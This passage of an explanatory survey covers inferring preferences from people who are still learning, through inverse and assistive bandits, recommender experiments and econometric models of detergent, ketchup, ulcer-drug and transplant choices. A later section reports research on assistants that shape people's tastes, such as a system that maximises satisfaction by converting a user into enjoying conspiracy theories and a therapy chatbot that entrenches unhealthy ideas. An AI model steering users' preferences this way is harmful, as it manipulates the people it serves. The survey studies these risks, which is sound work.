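An efficient player tries a worse arm only about n = 2 ln T/Δ² times, so the limit 1/√n is about Δ/√(2 ln T). The error is therefore larger for worse arms and falls slowly as the record grows. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles ln T and reduces the error by less than a third.

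A player's preferences are easier to infer when she explores more. Guo and colleagues vary the amount of exploration by replacing ln T in the bonus with (T^α − 1)/α, where α lies between 0 and 1. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, this term is 36 instead of 9.2. The player then tries an arm with a gap of 0.5 about 288 times instead of 74, which raises her regret from 37 to 144 and roughly halves the observer's error. With two arms, the error is roughly proportional to 1/√regret, so a more accurate estimate requires the player to incur more regret.

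### Tests on simulated players

Guo and colleagues checked these predictions over 100 runs of a UCB player choosing between two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5. The squared error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/regret, as predicted. With four arms with mean rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate because the player tried it least.

They also built tests from real data. In one, each arm was a way of charging a battery, and the payoff was the battery's lifetime, drawn from a distribution they fitted to laboratory data and physical simulations. With 20 charging methods, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the record grew. One method gave similar lifetimes at low and high temperature, but the observer estimated its lifetime more accurately at low temperature, where it was closer to that of the best alternative. In another test, the arms were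 up to 400 genes that might affect how a virus multiplies. Adding genes hardly changed the error for the one gene they followed.

The method suits these applications well, because a laboratory that runs a bandit algorithm knows which one it uses. In every test, the player was a program that followed the rule exactly. But Guo and colleagues point out that people tend to randomise their choices, and leave this as an open problem.

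The method also needs the player to try each arm many times, which nobody does when the arms are thousands of films. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where an arm's payoff is a weighted sum of its features, so trying one thriller provides information about others. It again uses a single sequence of choices, made by a player who eliminates arms in phases. Its tests include a demonstration built from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

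### Why knowing the rule makes the difference

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a no-regret learner's choices may reveal only which arm is best. Guo and colleagues can also recover the gaps between the arms' average rewards from such choices because they assume that the player follows a known rule, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider inference that has to work for every no-regret learner.

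Guo and colleagues give an example of a player whose choices don't reveal the gaps. She plays at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to whichever arm has given the best rewards. With T = 10,000 and two arms, she tries each arm about 232 times in about 464 rounds of exploration, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.9. Her average regret per round still falls to zero as T grows, so she is a no-regret learner. But in either case, an observer who took her for a UCB player and used the rule of thumb would infer a gap of 0.28. The corrected estimate would be close to zero, because the two arms have almost equal bonuses when she stops exploring.

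The no-regret property limits only the total payoff lost to exploration. It doesn't require the player to explore a slightly worse arm more than a much worse one. The UCB player does this because she compares payoffs each time she decides whether to return to an arm. The number and timing of her tries therefore depend on the gap in payoffs.

No regret can be enough by itself if the observer knows what the rejected options would have brought. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer how much advertisers value a click from their bids in online auctions, assuming only that the advertisers are no-regret learners. Suppose an advertiser always makes a low bid that brings 100 clicks at $1 each, and a high bid would have brought 150 clicks at $2 each. She has no regret only if

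100(v − 1) ≥ 150(v − 2),

where v is the value of a click to her, so v is at most $4. It must also be at least $1, or she would do better not to bid. She always does the same thing, like the learner who plays only arm 1, but her behaviour still puts limits on v. That is because the observer has to find only one number and can calculate what each possible bid would be worth for any value of it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies this idea to bidders in an experiment. It tries every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and picks the one under which the bidder has the least regret.

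### Inferring what the player believes

The rewards may also be the wrong thing to infer, because a player acts on her current beliefs about the arms, which can be wrong after a few unlucky payoffs. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover those beliefs at each moment. They study players who choose at random, with probabilities that reflect their uncertainty. The best-known example is Thompson sampling, in which the player plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what she has seen.

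Suppose a Thompson player has tried arm 1 nine times and arm 2 three times, and that her prior for each arm and the noise in the payoffs both have variance 1. Her remaining uncertainty then has variance 1/10 for arm 1 and 1/4 for arm 2. The observer can work this out from the counts alone. She plays arm 1 with probability

Φ(gap / √(1/10 + 1/4)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is how much better she thinks arm 1 is. If she plays arm 1 80% of the time, she must believe the gap is about 0.50.

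With more than two arms, Thompson sampling has no such simple formula, so Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation that has one. They prove that the error stays limited if the player's probabilities are close to those of the approximation. But the approximation can reduce accuracy by a fair amount. In the two-arm example, one version gives a gap of 0.69 instead of 0.50.

The method stops working once the player settles on an arm. Changing her choice probability from 80% to 81% changes the inferred gap by 0.02, but changing it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.16. The observer also has to estimate these probabilities, and estimating an 80% probability to within about one percentage point takes around 1,600 choices during which her beliefs don't change. Petriconi and colleagues get such data by simulating players who update their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds,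 which is hard to imagine in a person.

In the method's main test on other kinds of player, including Thompson sampling, the observer knew the exact probability of each choice. The test counted only rounds in which the player chose an arm other than her most-played one and each of those two arms had at least a 40% chance of being chosen. The method works best in such rounds, because the player is nearly undecided between the two arms. The overall error fell as play went on, but mainly because fewer rounds counted. In the rounds that counted, the error levelled off.

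## Assisting someone who is still finding out what they like

An observer who only watches a bandit player can draw the wrong conclusion without doing her any harm. An assistant acts on its conclusions, and its actions decide what she gets to try next. Chan and colleagues model this as an assistive bandit. In each round:

1. The person proposes an arm, based on the payoffs she has seen so far.
2. The assistant pulls either that arm or a different one.
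3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant never sees the payoff.

Suppose the office worker has an app that orders her coffee. She likes the coffee from cafe A half the time and from cafe B 80% of the time, and a coffee she likes is worth 1. An order from A is therefore worth 0.3 less on average than an order from B. The app's only information is which cafe she asked for and which one it ordered from.

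### Ordering what she asks for most

If she already knows how good both cafes are and errs only at random, the app can simply order from the cafe she has asked for most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret then never exceeds

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the worse arms, μ* and μᵢ are the average payoffs of the best arm and of arm i, and f* and fᵢ are the shares of rounds in which she proposes them. If she asks for B 80% of the time, the limit is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, however many coffees she drinks. Without the app she would lose 0.06 per coffee and pass 1.5 after 25 coffees.

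The same app can fail a learner. Suppose she knows how good A is but has never tried B, and always asks for the cafe with the higher average so far. She starts with B, and there is a 20% chance that the coffee disappoints her. If it does, her average for B is 0, so she asks for A next. If the app breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it orders from A too. Coffee from A tells her nothing about B, so she never asks for B again, and the app's count moves further towards A every day. She loses 0.3 per coffee from then on. A noisy expert's errors cancel out in a long count, but a longer count doesn't correct this mistake, because all her later requests follow from one unlucky coffee.

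She would have made this mistake without the app, so the app's fault is that it doesn't correct it. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar vicious circle in recommender systems. A small bias in the recommendations biases what the user learns, which biases her responses and then the next recommendations. The paper shows that a system can still find out what she likes if her own estimates improve fast enough. The system's regret after T recommendations grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is larger the more slowly she learns. At γ = 1/2 the regret grows in proportion to T, and the system never learns to recommend correctly.

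Chan and colleagues fix the cafe problem by scheduling exploration. The app overrides her requests in rounds that become rarer but never stop, and otherwise orders what she has asked for most often. It might override her on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between the two cafes. In 10,000 days it would do so 100 times, 50 for each cafe. After 50 coffees from B, her average for B will almost certainly be above 0.5, and she will ask for it.

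They prove that this brings the average regret down to zero for any "noisily greedy" person, meaning one who is more likely to propose the arm with the highest average so far than any other arm. The guarantee concerns the long run, and 10,000 daily coffees take 27 years. The app also switches only when her new requests outnumber the old ones, so if she starts to prefer B after asking for A 500 times, she has to ask for B about 500 times before the app follows.

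### A bad learner who is easy to help

An assistant can do better with a person who learns poorly than with one who learns well. Win-stay-lose-shift is an example. Without an assistant, someone who follows this rule leaves B after 20% of her visits and A after 50%, so in the long run she spends 2/7 of her time at A. She loses about 0.09 per coffee and never improves.

But each request still reveals whether the last coffee pleased her, as it did in the two-cafe example. The app can therefore reconstruct every payoff and run the best available bandit strategy on them. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then match the lowest regret achievable by anyone who saw the payoffs directly. This can work even if the person isn't trying to choose well. With two arms, for example, she could propose arm 1 after every good payoff and arm 0 after every bad one, whichever arm produced the payoff.

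This depends on payoffs being either good or bad. If she enjoyed her coffees to varying degrees, her decision to stay or shift would show only whether each one was good enough. It also requires her to react to the cafe the app chose, even when she had asked for the other one.

The amount of information in her proposals limits how well any assistant can do. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best beforehand, and the assistant is to pull a worse arm with probability at most f in a given round. Chan and colleagues show that her proposals up to then must carry at least

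(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best. With four arms and f = 10%, that is 0.8 bits, out of the 2 bits that would settle the question. The bound is loose. They derive it from Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from incomplete information, which in its exact form requires about 1.4 bits here. With two arms their simplified bound is never above zero and so demands nothing.

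Her proposals can only reflect information she has. An assistant that always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best stops her from gathering more, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it therefore cannot achieve the slow, logarithmic growth in regret of good bandit strategies.

### Five learners and fifty rounds

They tested these results in simulation, with four arms that each paid 0 or 1 and games of 50 rounds. The simulated people followed five learning rules:

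- ε-greedy, which picks the arm with the best average so far but a random arm 10% of the time;
- win-stay-lose-shift;
- Thompson sampling;
- the upper credible limit rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty and some Boltzmann noise, and which researchers use as a model of human bandit players;
- the Gittins index, which is the best possible strategy for a player who discounts future payoffs in an endless game.

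For each rule, the assistant was a neural network trained for that rule. It helped in all four cases where the learner had much room to improve. With assistance, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the 3.2 of the best rule without assistance.

They then paired every assistant with every kind of person. The table shows how much the assistant added to the total payoff, so a negative number means the person would have done better alone.

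| Actual person | Assumed ε-greedy | Assumed win-stay-lose-shift | Assumed Thompson | Assumed upper credible limit | Assumed Gittins | Assumed noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
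| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisy expert | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

An assistant that mistakes a learner for a noisy expert does harm in every case except when the learner follows the upper credible limit rule. For a learner using win-stay-lose-shift, regret works out from the figures to about 7.3 without help, 3.5 with an assistant that models the learner correctly, and 9.2 with one that assumes a noisy expert.

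Chan and colleagues write that modelling the person as a learner, even with the wrong rule, generally leads to lower regret than assuming a noisy expert. This is a fair generalization, but in 4 of the 20 combinations where the assistant assumes the wrong learning rule, it does worse than one that assumes a noisy expert. In three of these, the assistant expects a Gittins player. In the fourth, it expects win-stay-lose-shift, but the person follows the upper credible limit rule.

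Assuming the wrong learning model also often does harm. It left the person better off than no help in only 9 of the 20 cases, and on average it left her 0.24 worse off, compared with 1.27 for the noisy-expert model. The safest assumption was ε-greedy, which helped all four kinds of learner with room to improve. Chan and colleagues describe the Gittins assumption as harmful across the board, though it did help one of these four, by 0.74.

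The opposite error, treating a noisy expert as a learner, is usually mild. The assistant still helped her under four of the five rules. The exception was again the Gittins assistant, which left her 3.09 worse off. It may have relied too heavily on her proposals, since a real Gittins player makes almost no random errors.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. An assistant could match a Gittins player's results by copying her proposals, but the one trained for her left her 0.71 worse off, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

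The simulations also supported the information bound. Across several rules, including more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, assisted regret tended to be lower when the first five proposals carried more information (correlation −0.82). Less random players were easier to help. All the players were simulated, and their rules could not react to the assistant itself. A real person whose app keeps overruling her might stop asking for what she wants, or stop using the app.

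### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and either picks an arm itself or lets the person pick. It can see her choices only by giving up its turn. The trained assistants learned to pick arms evenly at first, so that the person could form a good estimate of each. Then they let her choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, they pulled the arm she seemed to like best.

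When the person was a noisy expert, the exploring stage disappeared because she already knew which arm was best. Win-stay-lose-shift also lost much of its advantage, since a person who leaves a good arm to signal a bad payoff now gets the payoff of the arm she switches to.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) derive a similar plan mathematically in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*. Their system recommends one item at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. She accepts unless another item is clearly better by her own estimates. The system first recommends items mainly to build up her experience, and only later starts dropping items she rejects.

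To find a user's best item with a chance of error δ, a recommender system that can't see how much she enjoys each item needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ. If it could see her enjoyment, a number proportional to log(1/δ) would be enough. Reducing the risk of error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations instead of about twice as many. The system can't be surer of her tastes than she is, and after a few bad experiences with the item that would have suited her best, she may reject it.

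The same stages appear when the assistant knows the truth and the person doesn't. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), Guan, Raman and Fang consider a doctor whose AI system chooses which medical tests she sees. If it always shows her the same tests, she never learns what the others mean, and she misjudges patients whenever she has to infer a missing result. They prove that the best policy varies the tests at first and then settles on a fixed set. In their two-test example, if each viewing halves her error and the discount factor is 0.99 per patient, alternating between the tests is better once their correlation exceeds about 0.12.

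An assistant can also spoil the observing stage by giving too much advice. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) shows that a recommender that always suggests a choice eventually stops learning, because users follow it blindly and their choices no longer reflect what they know. The recommender learns faster if it makes no suggestion when several options look about equally good.

### Correcting a bias that may be a taste

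Chan and colleagues' assistant can't see outcomes. The one in Koller, Patten and Vincze's *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) can see which class of outcome occurred, but not what that class is worth to the person. The simulated person explores sensibly but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and exaggerates small probabilities. The assistant is given the exact form of these biases. It looks for the payoffs that would explain the person's choices, then picks the arm that would be best without the biases.

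The experiment consisted of 300 games of 300 rounds with two arms. When the riskier arm was better, the person scored 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the assistant, while an undistorted player scored 100.44. The assistant closed about 12% of the gap, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the person's caution helped her score 161.41 alone, more than the undistorted player, and the assistant reduced this to 159.18 (p = 0.012). These results are weak, given that the assistant was told the exact form of her bias.

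Koller and colleagues consider it good that the assistant moves her closer to the undistorted player. But if losing really hurts her twice as much as winning pleases her, the assistant is overruling a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards implies that her choices can't show whether losing really hurts her that much.

### Most assistants still expect people to know what they want

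Research on assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first, now covers much larger problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible designs. The assistant cut the number of blocks a simulated builder had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took.

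The builder in this game can see the finished design from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise specifies that the person knows the objective. If the builder will recognise the house she likes only after seeing a few, the assistant has to solve a different problem, because an early block is no longer good evidence of the final design.

Limiting people's choices to help them may also work less well when they are still learning. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. When an AI system removed some of the possible actions, they did better than either people or the system alone. But the game scored everyone by the same measure. If the office worker's app removed B from the menu after one bad coffee, neither the worker nor the app would ever learn that B was the better cafe.

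Studies of shopping suggest that people often don't know their own preferences. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could say what they wanted. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

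Saracay and colleagues built simulated shoppers who know only a few of their preferences at first and need suitable examples or explanations to form the rest. One language model found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences, but the model and shopper together found it only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. None of the five models they tested exceeded 56%. The failures usually happened because the shopper had learned too little from the conversation to recognise the right item among the recommendations.

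Each simulated shopper has a target item from the beginning, and every preference the shopper "constructs" is a feature of that item. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model helps shoppers discover preferences that were already set. A model that talked shoppers into wanting something else would score badly, but with real people there is no target item to check against.

### Learning a taste or shaping it

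Chan and colleagues want the assistant to influence what the person learns. In their example, a robot shows someone a new desk arrangement that improves her posture and that she would never have tried. This influence is harmless in the bandit, because the payoffs are fixed and trying an arm can only give her more information about preferences she already has.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on the film site MovieLens that supports this view. For each of over 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the films that the site would have recommended into three groups. Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. The figure was 0.2 percentage points higher for films that the researchers only brought to users' attention, by asking what they expected of them, and 1.8 points higher for films that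 the site also recommended. Recommendations changed expectations most when users had been unsure about a film, as one would expect if recommendations provided information.

In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025), people who used a language model to find music reported that it helped them discover and describe their own tastes. These reports don't prove that the tastes existed beforehand. Aridor and colleagues found that users' expectations moved towards a recommendation site's predictions, which would happen whether or not the predictions were right.

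On another view, trying something can change how much a person likes it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. An assistant is therefore most likely to change the tastes of someone who is still finding out what she likes.

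In the cafe example, suppose each coffee from a cafe raises that cafe's value to her by 0.01. If the app mistakenly sends her to A for 40 days, A's value to her rises to 0.9, more than B's. By her original tastes the app made a serious mistake, but by her present tastes it is now ordering from the right place. Her requests for A would look the same if she had liked it all along.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when an assistant maximises the satisfaction of someone whose tastes can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first (−100), but it turns him into someone who enjoys them (+100 each time). If the system adds up his satisfaction at each moment, converting him raises the total whenever there are more than two steps. The assistive bandit also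 maximises total reward as the person experiences it, and this causes no trouble there only because her tastes are fixed.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences is also unsafe. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and keeps encouraging unhealthy ideas that the patient would otherwise have come to question. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the assistant could do nothing in many situations.

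Some theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round but assumes the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally without this restriction.

Experiments with language models give evidence for both views. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then assigned them one at random. A five-minute conversation with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human. Learning could explain this, since they may have underestimated the AI. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people,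 daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. The shift away from humans is harder to explain as learning, because people learn little about human listeners by talking to an AI.

Influence without learning is clearest when the effect is temporary. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had a brief conversation with one of three language models then gave personal concerns 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more weight than a control group did. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. If they had discovered something about their own values, it should have lasted longer.

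An experiment could separate the two views more directly by letting a person try both options many times, then assigning her one of them more often. If she is learning what she likes, her estimates should have settled by then, and the extra experience should hardly change her ranking. If her tastes are being shaped, she will drift towards the option she is assigned more often. Shi and colleagues' five-minute conversations can't provide this test, because someone who has tried an AI once still has plenty to learn about it.

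The distinction also matters for the stages of exploring, observing and exploiting. An assistant that explores evenly gives no option an advantage from familiarity, but once it exploits, it presents the same option repeatedly. If people come to like what is familiar, each repetition makes the assistant's guess look more correct.

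## Estimates from records of shoppers and doctors

In simulations, an estimate can be checked against the true reward, but records of real choices don't include one. Economists have still fitted learner models to such records since 1988, mainly to explain why people stay with familiar brands. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) review two decades of this work in *Learning Models*.

### A shopper who does not know the brands

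Most later studies build on Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In their model, a shopper doesn't know how well a brand of detergent cleans. Her belief about its quality is a normal distribution, which starts with mean m₀ and variance v₀. Each use gives her a noisy signal of the quality, with variance s², because some stains are harder to remove than others. Each advertisement gives her another signal, with variance a². After n uses with average result x̄ and k advertisements with average message ā, Bayes' rule gives

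1/v = 1/v₀ + n/s² + k/a²

m = v × (m₀/v₀ + n x̄/s² + k ā/a²).

If m₀ = 0 and v₀ = s² = 1, a first wash of quality 2 moves her estimate to 1 and halves its variance. Her beliefs depend only on the number of signals and their sum, so the order in which the signals arrive makes no difference.

A wash of quality q is worth w(q − rq²) to her, where w is how much she cares about quality and r is her aversion to risk. Her expected utility is then

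w × (m − rm² − r(v + s²)) − the cost of the price to her,

and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The variance v lowers the value of a brand she hardly knows.

If she plans ahead, an unfamiliar brand also has an advantage, because trying it will improve her later choices. This gain is smaller if she already knows the brand well or would learn little from a single use. The gain from trial encourages her to switch brands, even though risk aversion makes her loyal to familiar ones. Ching and colleagues warn that an observer can't tell from raw purchase data how strong each effect is without assuming a model.

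### A brand that gains buyers while tastes stay the same

Suppose a new detergent costs the same as an old one and is equally good. The shopper knows the old brand perfectly. She expects the new one to be as good but is unsure, with v₀ = s² = 1. Let w × r = 2, and assume she doesn't plan ahead. If every wash turns out as she expected, m never changes, and the new brand's only disadvantage is 2v.

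| Times she has used the new brand | Remaining variance | Chance that she picks it next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 38% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 45% |

Advertising has the same effect. If a² = 4, twelve advertisements that confirm what she expected raise the chance that she buys the new brand to 38% before she has ever used it. An observer who assumes she knows both brands would conclude that she disliked the new one at first and came to like it almost as much as the old one.

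### What the detergent records showed

Erdem and Keane used purchase records from Sioux Falls, South Dakota, for 1986 to 1988. During the last 51 weeks, television meters also recorded which advertisements each household saw. Erdem and Keane estimated the model on those weeks, for 167 households and seven brands, and used the earlier purchases to work out what each household already knew. Three of the brands were new, and some households were more familiar with them than others.

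In this model, households with long experience of every brand have nothing left to learn, so an observer can infer their tastes and price sensitivity from their choices. The observer can't infer their risk aversion, r, because in a fully informed household changing r has the same effect as changing the scale of quality. To estimate r and the prior uncertainty, the observer has to compare households that know a brand with households still learning about it.

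The estimates implied that shoppers dislike risk, start with fairly precise beliefs about new detergents, and learn much more from using a detergent than from seeing an advertisement. Erdem and Keane compared the learning model, with and without planning, with a standard model that has no learning, in which recent purchases directly raise the chance of buying a brand again. They used a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower scores are better. The standard model scored 7,531, the learning model without planning 7,384, and the learning model with planning 7,378.

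The two kinds of model also gave different results for advertising, which had no significant effect in the alternative model. When Erdem and Keane simulated the learning model and raised the share of households that saw an advertisement for the brand Surf each week from 23% to 70%, sales hardly changed for four months but had risen substantially after seven or eight.

The records gave little information about how much shoppers plan ahead. The estimated weekly discount factor was 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02, so a shopper might value next year's detergent as highly as this year's or at only 13% of this year's. Erdem and Keane fixed the factor at 0.995. The better fit of the learning models is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the models allowed no other source of loyalty. Ching and colleagues describe Osborne's later study of detergent purchases, which allowed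 for both learning and a cost of switching brands and found evidence of both.

### What people expected at the start

Erdem and Keane also had trouble estimating the prior mean, m₀. They assumed that every shopper initially expects each brand's quality to equal the true average across all brands, and is equally uncertain about each. This makes shoppers' expectations correct on average.

Suppose the shopper in the example above is joined by a second, who doesn't mind risk at all but wrongly expects the new brand to be 2 units worse than the old one. Every wash shows her that the two brands are equally good, so after n uses her estimate of the gap is 2/(n + 1), which is 2 at first, 1 after one use, 0.5 after three and 0.2 after nine. Her chances of picking the new brand are the same as in every row of the table, so no number of purchases could show which shopper was cautious and which was misinformed.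 The assumption of correct expectations removes this ambiguity by ruling out the second shopper, just as Giles and Chan's observer had to know that the learner's estimates started at zero.

A wrong assumption about when people reconsider a choice can also make their estimated preferences look strange. Goettler and Clay studied customers who never changed their payment plan, and assumed that they reviewed it in every period. Their model could explain the lack of switching only with a switching cost of $208 a month. Grubb and Osborne suggested instead that people rarely think about their plan.

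### Habit, stocks and fixed differences

Past purchases can predict the next one even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90% of the time and the other half buy it 10% of the time, regardless of what they bought before. Someone who bought A last time will buy it again with probability 82%, and someone who didn't will buy it with probability 18%. An observer who assumes all shoppers have the same tastes will conclude that buying A makes people want it. *A Framework for Investigating Habits, “The Hand of the Past,” and Heterogeneity* demonstrates the effect with records of ketchup purchases.

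Allowing for differences in people's tastes doesn't fully separate those differences from learning. Ching and colleagues cite a proof by Chamberlain that, when people choose among separate options, some sufficiently complicated mixture of fixed tastes can always explain the data without any effect of past choices. Any test for learning therefore requires assumptions about how tastes vary.

Stockpiling is another rival explanation. *Brand and Quantity Choice Dynamics Under Price Uncertainty* (Erdem, Imai and Keane, 2003) models ketchup purchases by assuming that households know the brands, store bottles and form expectations about future prices. A later model, in which shoppers learn about quality partly from prices, fitted essentially the same data about equally well. Both models predict that frequent discounts make people less willing to pay full price, either because they come to think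 the brand is poor (the learning model) or because they wait for the next discount (the storage model). An observer inferring preferences would want to know which, because only the learning model implies that shoppers think less of the ketchup.

Ching and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the available computers could not fully estimate a model that included both learning and household stocks. Using an approximate method, they found that learning mattered a good deal for disposable nappies and stocks mattered much less. Nappies suit the question because first-time parents start buying them with little experience of the brands.

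Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi tested for learning in purchases of margarine and frozen orange juice. They reasoned that if learning explains loyalty, the effect of the last purchase should fade as a household gains experience. It didn't, and they took this as evidence against learning. Ching and colleagues object that a single use can make a brand more or less attractive, depending on how it went, so the learning model doesn't predict a clear pattern. Two of these three reviewers designed the model they are defending, but the objection is sound. An effect that lasts in very experienced households suggests that habit or something like it affects what they buy, but it doesn't rule out learning among newer customers.

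### Finding the right ulcer drug

Everyone who buys a detergent is learning about the same quality, but each patient may respond differently to a medicine. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, studied prescriptions for ulcers and similar complaints in Rome between 1990 and 1992. They followed 34,972 patients and grouped all drugs except the four leading ones into a fifth category.

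In their model, a doctor knows how a drug's effects vary across patients but not how it will affect this one. Each prescription gives two signals. One is how well the drug relieves symptoms, which determines how the patient feels, and the other is how well it cures, which determines whether she needs another prescription. If m and V are the mean and variance of the belief about symptom relief, s² is the variance of the signal and p is the price, the expected utility is

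−exp(−rm + r²(s² + V)/2) − αp,

where α is how much the price matters.

The estimated standard deviation of symptom relief across patients was 1.57. This is large compared with the differences between the drugs' averages, so the best drug for one patient is often not the best for another. For ranitidine, the market leader, the signal had a standard deviation of 1.00. By the updating formula, one prescription removes 71% of the initial variance. With the estimated r of 0.99, a first prescription that works exactly as expected cuts the first term of the formula by 58%, which makes staying with the drug much more attractive. In Crawford and Shum's simulations, patients who learned this way did about as well as they would have with no uncertainty.

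Patients tended to stay on the same drug, and those on ranitidine got it again 94% of the time. Crawford and Shum attribute this to risk aversion. Their argument again relies on doctors being right on average. If they are, a first try is as likely to disappoint as to please, so without risk aversion it shouldn't make a repeat more likely overall. But a doctor who repeats prescriptions out of habit would produce the same pattern, and the model doesn't include habit.

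The model treats doctor and patient as a single decision-maker, so the inferred preferences could belong to either. It also counts patients as cured if their prescriptions stop well before the records end. Some of them may have given up on treatment, and more than half of all patients had only one prescription.

Crawford and Shum relaxed the assumption of correct expectations for omeprazole, which had just entered the market. They let doctors' initial beliefs about the drug vary from one half-year to the next. For the most common type of patient, the expected curing effect rose from −0.007 in late 1990 to 0.015 in late 1992. The 1990 estimate has a standard error of 0.011, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

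### Beliefs that change over 25 years

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) focus on estimating how decision-makers' beliefs change. They apply their method to liver transplants in the United States, where someone must choose a patient from the waiting list when an organ becomes available. The observer sees each patient's features and who received the organ, but not how the decision-makers judged the result.

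In the model, the reward for giving the organ to patient a is a weighted sum of the patient's features, ρ·x(a). The decision-maker doesn't know the weights ρ. For each organ, she draws weights ρₜ from her current belief, as in Thompson sampling, and chooses a patient by the Boltzmann formula, with ρₜ·x(a) as the value of patient a.

Hüyük and colleagues estimate the path of beliefs in two ways. The first assumes a Bayesian learner who updates by the normal formula, extended to several weights. The observer guesses the true weights and the initial belief, simulates hidden rewards that would fit the choices, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. The second has no learning rule and assumes only that small changes in belief are more likely than large ones. It can't estimate the true weights, because it doesn't link beliefs to outcomes.

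They tested both on simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients. The table shows the average error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights.

| Simulated decision-maker | Equal weights (blind guess) | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Bayesian learner assumed | Gradual drift assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by Thompson sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
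| Learns everything at once, halfway | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns steadily | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then partly regresses | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each new method did best when its own assumption was closest to the truth. The first row is surprising because ordinary IRL correctly assumes a stationary demonstrator there, yet its error was twice that of the Bayesian-learner method. Ordinary IRL's standard error over five runs was 0.24, so some of the advantage in the table may not come from modelling learning. In the last row, the three methods perform about equally.

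T-REX, which ranks behaviour by time, was about three times worse than the blind guess at finding the true weights. It assumes that later cases turn out better, but later patients may be sicker, even if the decisions have improved.

### What the transplant records showed

Hüyük and colleagues applied the drift method to the real records, which run from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 transplants and compared each recipient with two other people on the waiting list at the time. They then calculated each feature's share of the total weight.

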